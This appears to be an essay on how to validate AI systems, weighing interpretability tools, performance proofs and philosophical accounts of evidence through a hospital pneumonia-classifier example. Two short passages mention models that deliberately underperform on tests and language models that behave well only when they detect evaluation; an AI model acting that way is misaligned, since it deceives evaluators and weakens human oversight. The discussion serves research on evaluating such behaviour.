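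Recent tests of sparse autoencoders have been disappointing. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an attempt to detect harmful requests. Probes that used sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary probes on kinds of prompts absent from their training data, and the team gave this line of research lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on more than 100 datasets, including ones with few examples, wrong labels or a distribution shift, and found no consistent advantage. Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. The resulting features received about the same automated interpretability scores as features from trained models, so a plausible-looking feature, like a plausible-looking attribution map, is weak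 evidence of what a model has learned.

Sparse autoencoders may still be useful for finding hypotheses to test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes attempts to restore the abilities of models that deliberately did badly on tests. Steering with sparse autoencoder features had moderate success, while steering with an ordinary probe's direction had hardly any effect. An evaluator should treat a feature's label as a hypothesis and check it by intervening on new data.

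### Accuracy guarantees from understanding a model

If researchers understand how a model works, they should be able to prove something about how well it performs. Gross and colleagues (2024) did this for very small language models in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each model receives a few whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. With four numbers, there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them would prove its accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. But ten numbers would give about $10^{18}$ inputs, too many to run.

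Understanding the mechanism makes a shorter proof possible. The models have a component called attention, which sets how much weight each number in the input gets. Larger numbers get more weight, and the model outputs the number with the most. An error occurs if the smaller numbers together get enough weight to outweigh the largest. One can show that the worst cases are inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last one in the list, and one other. The proof therefore has to check on the order of $64^3$, or about 262,000, combinations, even when the list is long. If the model gets the worst case in a group of inputs right, it must get the whole group right. If it gets the worst case wrong, the proof counts the whole group as wrong, so the result is a lower bound on accuracy.

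Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of such proofs and applied them to 151 separately trained models. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism and generally guaranteed a lower accuracy. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful explanation of the model gave better bounds. Such proofs are therefore a useful check on an explanation, because one that merely sounds right will not support a good bound.

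The method is far from working on the models that people use. A trained network contains many small irregularities that aren't part of any neat mechanism. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all push the output in the wrong direction at once. Even in these tiny models, the assumed errors added up quickly. In a network with many layers, they could reduce the guarantee to little more than 0%, however well the model performs.

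A proof of a model's accuracy needs an exact description of the possible inputs and how often each occurs. Gross and colleagues could provide one because they defined every list of numbers as equally likely. Their guarantee therefore has no sampling error. Nobody can specify which X-rays Hospital B will take next year, or how often each kind will occur, so a proof about the pneumonia classifier could at most guarantee its accuracy on a set of images the researchers had defined.

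## Whether statistical tests are enough without knowledge of mechanism

Researchers can explain only small parts of a large network, and what they learn about one version may not be true of the next. A hospital could reasonably skip trying to explain the classifier, test it thoroughly on its patients and rely on the results, as doctors do with many drugs. Philosophers of medicine have argued for years about whether such tests are enough, and some now apply their arguments to AI.

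### Evidential Pluralism

Supporters of evidence-based medicine, a movement from the early 1990s, trust randomised trials and other comparative studies more than reasoning about how a treatment ought to work. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a cause takes both kinds of evidence. Their view has grown into a theory called Evidential Pluralism, which Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) defend in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* According to the theory, researchers who want to establish that A causes B must show that the two are correlated and that they are linked by a mechanism that can account for the size of the correlation. They should therefore assess mechanistic studies alongside association studies. The University of Kent writes in its overview of the theory that establishing a cause "normally" requires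 establishing both correlation and mechanism, so there may be exceptions.

The argument starts from the fact that A and B can be correlated without A causing B. B may cause A, a confounder may cause both, the researchers may have selected their cases badly, or the correlation may be due to chance. If A does cause B, it must do so by some mechanism. That mechanism, together with anything that strengthens or counteracts it, should produce an effect about as large as the one observed.

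In the trial at Hospital B, patients with pneumonia got their first antibiotic 35 minutes sooner on days with the flag. The supposed mechanism is that radiologists read flagged X-rays earlier, so physicians get the report earlier. The hospital can check this in its records. If radiologists read these X-rays 30 minutes earlier, the mechanism accounts for most of the gain. If they read them only 10 minutes earlier, most of the gain comes from something else. Perhaps physicians start antibiotics as soon as they see a flag, in which case false alarms are putting healthy people on antibiotics.

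Evidential Pluralism requires evidence that a suitable mechanism exists, but not a full description of it. Williamson (2025), in *Is causal inference just statistical inference?*, points out that a randomised trial provides this evidence indirectly, because random assignment makes a confounder an unlikely explanation. A mechanistic study provides more direct evidence, because researchers predict some feature of the mechanism, such as the earlier reading, and look for it.

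Williamson also suggests that the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed when other scientists repeated the studies, arose partly because researchers inferred causes from statistics alone. He may be right, but he offers no data to distinguish this explanation from small samples and selective publication.

The theory was designed for causal claims, so it applies directly to the claim that a flag shortens the wait for antibiotics, or that a scanner's mark makes the classifier flag an X-ray. It applies less directly to a claim about accuracy. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) note in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a symptom helps diagnose a disease even though it is an effect of the disease, and that an association produced by a confounder can support useful forecasts within a specified setting. If Hospital B tests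 the classifier on a random sample of its own X-rays, it can learn how often the classifier is right there without knowing why.

In *Integrating Evidence into the Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Love, Matthews and colleagues (2024) apply the distinction between association and mechanistic studies to AI tools for the construction industry. They conclude that association studies alone can't provide reliable explanations of a tool's outputs. A builder can still measure how often the tool correctly forecasts delays on its own projects. Williamson's two-page article *Evidential Pluralism and Explainable AI* (2021) also connects Evidential Pluralism with AI, but most work on the theory concerns medicine, social policy and law.

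### Extending a result to a new setting

Evidential Pluralism also includes an account of external validity. Researchers who have established an effect in one population may infer that it holds in another if the mechanisms in the two are similar enough. The mechanisms must be similar in everything that substantially changes the effect, including anything that counteracts it.

The University of Kent's overview lists a paper by Park, Steel and Maine on the failed roll-out of efavirenz, an HIV drug, in Zimbabwe. The drug had done well in trials elsewhere, but a gene variant common in Zimbabwe makes people break it down slowly, so the standard dose can leave too much in their blood and cause side effects such as hallucinations. The trials were right about the people in them, but doctors who relied on them also needed to know that how the body removes the drug affects the result and differs between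 populations.

For the pneumonia classifier, the relevant mechanism is that the infection changes the lung tissue, the tissue affects the image, and the image determines the flag. The software is identical at both hospitals, so the last step is the same for any given image. But the patients, the scanners and how radiologists diagnose pneumonia can differ. Pearl and Bareinboim apply this reasoning in their selection diagrams, which make explicit what "similar enough" means for a particular claim.

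### Two explanations of the same score

A calculation shows what knowledge of mechanism can add to a test score. Suppose the classifier is 90% accurate on held-out X-rays from Hospital A. Either it uses the lungs and will be 88% accurate at Hospital B, or it uses a marker that Hospital A puts on its images and will be 55% accurate at Hospital B. Before the test, the developers consider these two hypotheses equally likely.

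Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses according to how much better one of them predicted it:

$$\frac{P(\text{lungs}\,|\,E)}{P(\text{marker}\,|\,E)} = \frac{P(\text{lungs})}{P(\text{marker})} \times \frac{P(E\,|\,\text{lungs})}{P(E\,|\,\text{marker})}.$$

Both hypotheses predicted the 90% equally well, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay even. The expected accuracy at Hospital B is

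$$0.5 \times 88\% + 0.5 \times 55\% = 71.5\%.$$

Testing 100,000 more X-rays from Hospital A would not change this. Mukundan and colleagues give the general form of the problem. Let $o$ be everything the researchers record and $z$ something they can't observe, here the feature the classifier uses. Then any rule $q(z|o)$ for assigning hidden features to records gives a complete account,

$$p_q(o, z) = p(o)\,q(z|o),$$

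and all these accounts agree exactly about the records. For example, a health agency that counts 1,000 cases of influenza may be seeing half of 2,000 infections or a tenth of 10,000. A more exact count would not tell it which. It needs a different kind of evidence, such as blood tests on a random sample of the population.

For the classifier, a different kind of evidence could come from adding the marker to X-rays that lack it. Suppose the outputs stay the same. This result has a 90% chance if the classifier uses the lungs, and a 10% chance if it uses the marker, because the developers may have copied the marker badly. The experiment therefore favours the lungs by 9 to 1, and the expected accuracy becomes

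$$0.9 \times 88\% + 0.1 \times 55\% = 84.7\%.$$

The classifier has a 90% chance of being 88% accurate at Hospital B and a 10% chance of being 55% accurate. The 84.7% figure is the weighted average of these, not its accuracy under either hypothesis. A hospital that could not tolerate 55% accuracy should therefore still test the classifier locally.

The local test could be surprisingly small. Suppose the classifier is right on 17 of 20 randomly chosen X-rays from Hospital B. This favours the lungs by

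$$\left(\frac{0.88}{0.55}\right)^{17} \times \left(\frac{0.12}{0.45}\right)^{3} \approx 56 \text{ to } 1.$$

If the classifier uses the lungs, about nine labelled X-rays from Hospital B would typically provide as much evidence as the experiment with the marker. So a hospital that can label even a few of its own X-rays gains much less from the experiment than one that can't label any.

However, the 20 X-rays are this informative only because the developers have narrowed the possibilities to two. Without any hypotheses, they could conclude from 17 right answers out of 20 only that the accuracy is probably between 64% and 95%. If the classifier uses something the developers didn't consider and is 70% accurate at Hospital B, it has about a one in ten chance of getting at least 17 of the 20 right, and the 56 to 1 figure would then be seriously misleading.

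Knowledge of the disease can also change how likely it seems, before anyone examines the classifier, that it uses a real sign rather than a shortcut. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease with visible signs in the retina that a program could detect in photographs. Ratti and Zuchowski, two philosophers at the University of Bristol, discuss the opposite case in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026). They cite an argument by the philosopher Juan Durán against programs said to detect criminality from photographs of faces. The categories these programs use have no basis in research on crime. If a shortcut seemed 99 times as likely as a real sign of criminality before an experiment, a result favouring the real sign by 9 to 1 would still leave the shortcut 11 times as likely. A high score on held-out photographs would not make the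 real sign any more likely if a shortcut could produce the same score.

### The case for testing without understanding

Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work. In an influential 2019 article that Ratti and Zuchowski discuss, the philosopher London calls medical knowledge "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Doctors may know that patients who take a drug tend to recover, but have no theory that would have predicted this and no way to trace how the drug acts in the body. They manage this ignorance by relying on trials. London argues that AI systems have the same three characteristics and that people can manage them in the same way. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this a consistency argument, because London is asking people to judge AI systems by the standards they already accept for other medical interventions.

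Mayo (2022), in *The AI/ML Wars*, quotes two groups of researchers who take a similar view. Ghassemi and colleagues give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which numerous randomised trials have established is safe and effective, although scientists have competing explanations of how it relieves pain. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore want developers to test AI systems in as many different populations as possible instead of explaining individual decisions. Babic and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on how a system performs when its intended users operate it, with clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices.

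The example of acetaminophen does not refute Evidential Pluralism. Good trials are indirect evidence that some mechanism links the drug to pain relief, and the theory doesn't require anyone to know every part of that mechanism. The two sides disagree more about what to do when nobody has run a trial on the people who will take the drug or use the AI system.

Babic and colleagues also call explanations of black boxes "fool's gold". They mean methods that fit a simple model to the outputs of a complicated one, then present how the simple model works as an explanation of the complicated one. Their criticism does not apply to experiments that change an X-ray and record how the classifier itself responds.

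The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects black boxes for important decisions. As Mayo reports, she proposes that nobody should use one when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The interpretable model of pneumonia deaths that Caruana and colleagues built would have met that condition. Mayo doesn't take a side, but she supports trials where they are feasible and doubts that interpretability is enough to validate a model. The asthma term in the pneumonia model supports her doubt, because the model was interpretable but still dangerous to use for deciding which patients could go home.

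A stronger objection to mechanistic evidence is its poor record in medicine. Jones and colleagues cite examples collected by Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, of harmful practices that once seemed to have a good rationale. Doctors bled their patients and told parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs. They also gave antiarrhythmic drugs after heart attacks, because irregular heartbeats often preceded death and the drugs suppressed them. When researchers ran a large trial, patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate than those who did not. Jones and colleagues also mention aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that US regulators approved largely on mechanistic evidence and its maker later abandoned.

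Miriam Solomon, another philosopher whom Jones and colleagues quote, says such reasoning can be so persuasive because an account of a mechanism can seem complete even when it leaves out other mechanisms that interfere. Similarly, a developer who finds neurons that respond to inflamed lung tissue could give a convincing explanation of how an AI classifier works that leaves out another part of the network, which responds to the scanner.

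In Howick's examples, doctors used a theory about a mechanism in place of a comparative study. Evidential Pluralism requires both, so its supporters can say that they would not have accepted the antiarrhythmic drugs' benefit as established. This is a good reply for a population in which researchers have run a trial. It is weaker when researchers extend a result to a population without a trial, because similarity of mechanism then has to replace the missing comparison. The hidden differences that Solomon warns about could make the extension wrong.

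Some researchers would say that prediction doesn't require knowledge of mechanism. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman urged his colleagues to treat nature as a black box and look for programs that predict its outputs well. According to the passage Mayo quotes, the theory behind this approach assumes only that the data are independent draws from one unknown distribution. A barometer is useful for forecasting storms although it doesn't cause them. But it stops being useful if someone carries it up a mountain without recalibrating it, because altitude also lowers the pressure. Someone who knew only that low readings had preceded storms in one town would not anticipate this.

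### Trusting the way a system was built

Another argument against requiring an explanation is that a method's reliability can justify trust in its results, a view philosophers call reliabilism. Durán (2025) defends a version called computational reliabilism, arguing that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's outputs without knowing how its internal functions and variables produce them. The justification can come from outside the algorithm, for example from careful validation.

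Ratti and Zuchowski develop a version for machine learning from the way researchers develop drugs. A molecule is not a treatment by itself. Researchers have to find out at what dose, for which patients and for what purpose it works, and this information is part of what they produce. Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to compile a similar body of information, a "learning ensemble", for each AI system. For the pneumonia classifier, it would cover:

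| Part | What developers would document |
|---|---|
| Boundaries of reliability | The intended users, the scanners and software, the source and quality of the X-rays |
| Performance | Error rates overall and in subgroups, the choice of metric, the uncertainty of each output |
| Function | What the flag is for, and evidence that it can serve this purpose |

Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish ensemble-reliability (working consistently in the original setting) from use-reliability (working consistently in a new one). A hospital judges use-reliability by comparing its own conditions with the documented ones. They include explanation tools such as attribution maps, but only to expose shortcuts, not to prove that a system works.

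One of their cases shows why a high score is not enough. In 2020 Poore and colleagues reported a system that identified 32 types of cancer from traces of microbes in tumour samples, with 95% to 100% accuracy. They had treated 7.2% of the DNA fragments as non-human because these did not match the standard human genome. But tumours mutate heavily, so human fragments may not match it either, and the databases used to link the fragments to microbes are known to contain mislabelled human DNA. Gihawi and colleagues later showed that these problems had invalidated the results. Some of the microbes were known only from extreme environments, which was a warning sign.

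Ratti and Zuchowski use this case to argue for documenting data and checking results against existing knowledge. The case also supports a modest version of the argument for knowing mechanisms. People could see that something was wrong without examining how the network worked, but they needed to know how tumours change and where microbes live.

They make a similar argument about asthma and pneumonia. They think the lesson is to document that the deaths in the data occurred under current treatment, rather than to use a simpler model. With that record, a hospital would have known not to use the predictions to decide who needs treatment, but it would still have needed something like the readable asthma term to see which patients were in danger. Both approaches depend on someone knowing what hospitals do for patients with asthma.

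Use-reliability has a related difficulty. Hospitals A and B differ in countless ways, including their scanners, their patients' ages and the colour of their walls, and a hospital can't decide which differences matter from a list of documented conditions alone. People ignore the walls because they know roughly how an X-ray is made. Reliabilists therefore need some knowledge of the wider mechanism, even if they don't need a detailed account of the network.

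A developer's record can still be useful evidence. Suppose 18 of a company's last 20 classifiers stayed within three percentage points of their original accuracy at new hospitals. If the next classifier comes from the same process and has a similar task, its chance of staying within three points is probably between 70% and 97%. This evidence also applies to new versions, unless the company changes its process. But few companies publish all their failures, and a hospital that sees only the successes can't calculate the success rate.

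Other critics object that reliability alone can't justify using a system. Smart and colleagues argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that reliability is insufficient when the decision to deploy a model needs a moral justification. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) write in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that people can assess reliability only by considering who uses a system and what is ethically at stake. For example, a 5% error rate may be acceptable when a system decides which X-ray to read first but not when it decides which patients to send home. These objections apply equally to systems that researchers fully understand.

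### The extrapolator's circle

Extending results by comparing mechanisms runs into a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel named the extrapolator's circle. Researchers have to study the target to show that its mechanism is similar. If they can study it thoroughly enough to confirm the whole mechanism, they could probably have measured the effect there directly, without the original study.

In his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, Steel replies that researchers don't have to know the target's whole mechanism. They can work out the mechanism in a population they can study, then compare the two populations only at the stages where they are likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould on grain and nuts. It causes liver cancer in rats but has little effect on mice, and testing it on people would be unethical. Researchers instead compared how mouse, rat and human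 livers process the poison. Mouse livers neutralise it much more effectively than rat livers do, and human livers are more like those of rats, so the rat was the better guide to the danger for people.

Steel adds that researchers need only compare a later stage if every earlier difference that matters must change what happens there. This fails if the cause can also reach the outcome by a route that bypasses that stage. Researchers also need to know something about the target to judge where it is likely to differ. In 2013 Howick and colleagues still listed the circle among their objections to mechanistic evidence. Steel's reply works best when researchers already know a lot about both populations, as biologists do about livers.

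The circle is smaller for an AI system because both hospitals use the same software. The hospitals can also compare some of the earlier stages without diagnosing anyone. For example, each could X-ray the same plastic model of a chest and run the classifier on the images. If the scores differed, the cause would be the scanners or the image processing. Comparing a few dozen ordinary images would probably reveal whether one department stored them with inverted colours, as Mount Sinai's did.

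These checks do not cover differences in the patients or in what radiologists call pneumonia. To find out whether Hospital B's radiologists apply the same standard to the same kinds of shadow, somebody has to collect their verdicts on a sample of X-rays. The hospital could then count the classifier's errors on that sample, so Steel's reply doesn't save it any work for this kind of difference.

### Bias in mechanistic evidence

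Considering mechanistic evidence might give people more room to reach the conclusion they want, even if such evidence is useful in principle. Jones and colleagues report several versions of this worry. Andreoletti and Teira argue that a rule such as "approve the drug after two successful trials" is harder to manipulate than a standard that requires judgement. Howick thinks that giving mechanisms more weight helps drug companies, which would like to win approval without long trials. Alex Broadbent calls the discovery of mechanisms a good goal for research into causes "but a lousy method".

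Jones and colleagues reply that "mechanistic" describes what a study is about, not how it is done. A mechanistic study can be a randomised trial, a laboratory experiment, a computer model or a set of interviews, so it makes no sense to rank all mechanistic studies below other designs. Reviewers can check each study for bias, and where no checklist exists for a design, experts can write and test one. Requiring a review to include every relevant study also makes it harder for reviewers to pick convenient ones.

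They add that different designs tend to have different biases, so each study can be used to check the others. Suppose an association study and a mechanistic study each have a 20% chance of wrongly favouring a system. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 4% of the time. If their errors always have the same source, both will be wrong 20% of the time, and the second study adds no protection. Studies of an AI system could easily share a source of error. For example, if developers run both the held-out test and the experiment with the marker on X-rays from Hospital A, neither will reveal a problem that occurs only with another hospital's scanners.

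Jones and colleagues also argue that their theory sets a higher standard than usual. Researchers must be confident of the effect, and confident that further research will not greatly reduce that confidence. A confidence interval that excludes zero is not enough. This higher standard should reduce the adoption of useless systems, but it will also delay some useful ones, and Jones and colleagues say less about the delay. Wilde (2025), in *Evidential Pluralism and accounts of establishing*, would prefer not to tie the theory to a particular account of what "establishing" a cause means.

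Their reply succeeds as a defence of mechanistic studies in general, but it is less convincing for evidence from AI companies. Jones and colleagues note that mechanistic research in medicine is often free of industry funding, but the company that sells an AI system may be the only one with access to its internal numbers. The company can try many explanations and publish the most reassuring. Hospital B should therefore ask for experiments the hospital can repeat, and for the predictions the company wrote down beforehand. A fixed rule about sensitivity and specificity on the hospital's own patients would be much harder to manipulate.

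### How AI systems differ from drugs

The main weakness of the comparison with drugs is that AI systems change quickly. Acetaminophen is the same molecule it was fifty years ago, so evidence from trials in many countries has accumulated. A company may replace an AI system before anyone has finished a trial of it. Unless the hospital can show that the new version keeps the benefit, it has much less reason to rely on an old trial than a doctor has with a drug. Knowing the wider mechanism can help the hospital judge whether the benefit will last. If the flag saved time only because radiologists read flagged X-rays first, an update that changes the flag's colour probably won't matter, but one that delivers it ten minutes later probably will.

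Mechanistic findings about the old version's internal numbers may be out of date too, but the developers can run the same 200 X-rays through the new version, with and without the scanner's mark, in a few minutes. The hospital can also test the new version on X-rays it has already labelled, provided that they still resemble its current ones and the company hasn't used them for development. Updates are therefore a much bigger problem for trials of patient outcomes than for tests of accuracy or experiments on inputs.

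AI systems are also easier to experiment on than patients. A doctor can't observe how a patient who took a drug would have done without it, and needs a comparison group to estimate this. A developer can give the classifier the same X-ray with and without the mark. If the classifier always gives the same output for the same input, any difference in output must come from the edit. Howick and colleagues complain that knowledge of mechanisms often comes from laboratories and may not apply outside them. That is less of a problem when developers can test the whole system that hospitals use instead of an isolated part, though the images they edit still come from particular patients and scanners.

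Solomon's warning about incomplete accounts applies fully to AI. Researchers can read every number in a network without knowing what the numbers do together, and the most complete explanations so far concern small circuits or tiny models. A few hundred labelled X-rays from one hospital are better evidence of the pneumonia classifier's accuracy there than any explanation now available. An experiment that exposes a shortcut is more useful to a company that sells the classifier to 200 hospitals, because the company can then warn all of them at once, including those that have not labelled any X-rays.

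Rare failures are harder to find by counting. To show that the software attaches a flag to the wrong patient's record less than once in 100,000 cases, a hospital would need about 300,000 independent cases without a failure. But the part of the software that attaches flags is ordinary code rather than a neural network, so engineers can read it and may find that it mishandles files from portable machines.

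The analogy with drugs fails most seriously for language models that may recognise a test. A drug is chemically the same inside and outside a trial, but a model might behave well only when it detects signs of a test. Experiments on the model's internal representations could in principle show how it would behave without those signs, before it does any harm. These experiments have given conflicting results so far, so an evaluator who can't rule out that the model recognised the tests should claim only that it behaved well in them.
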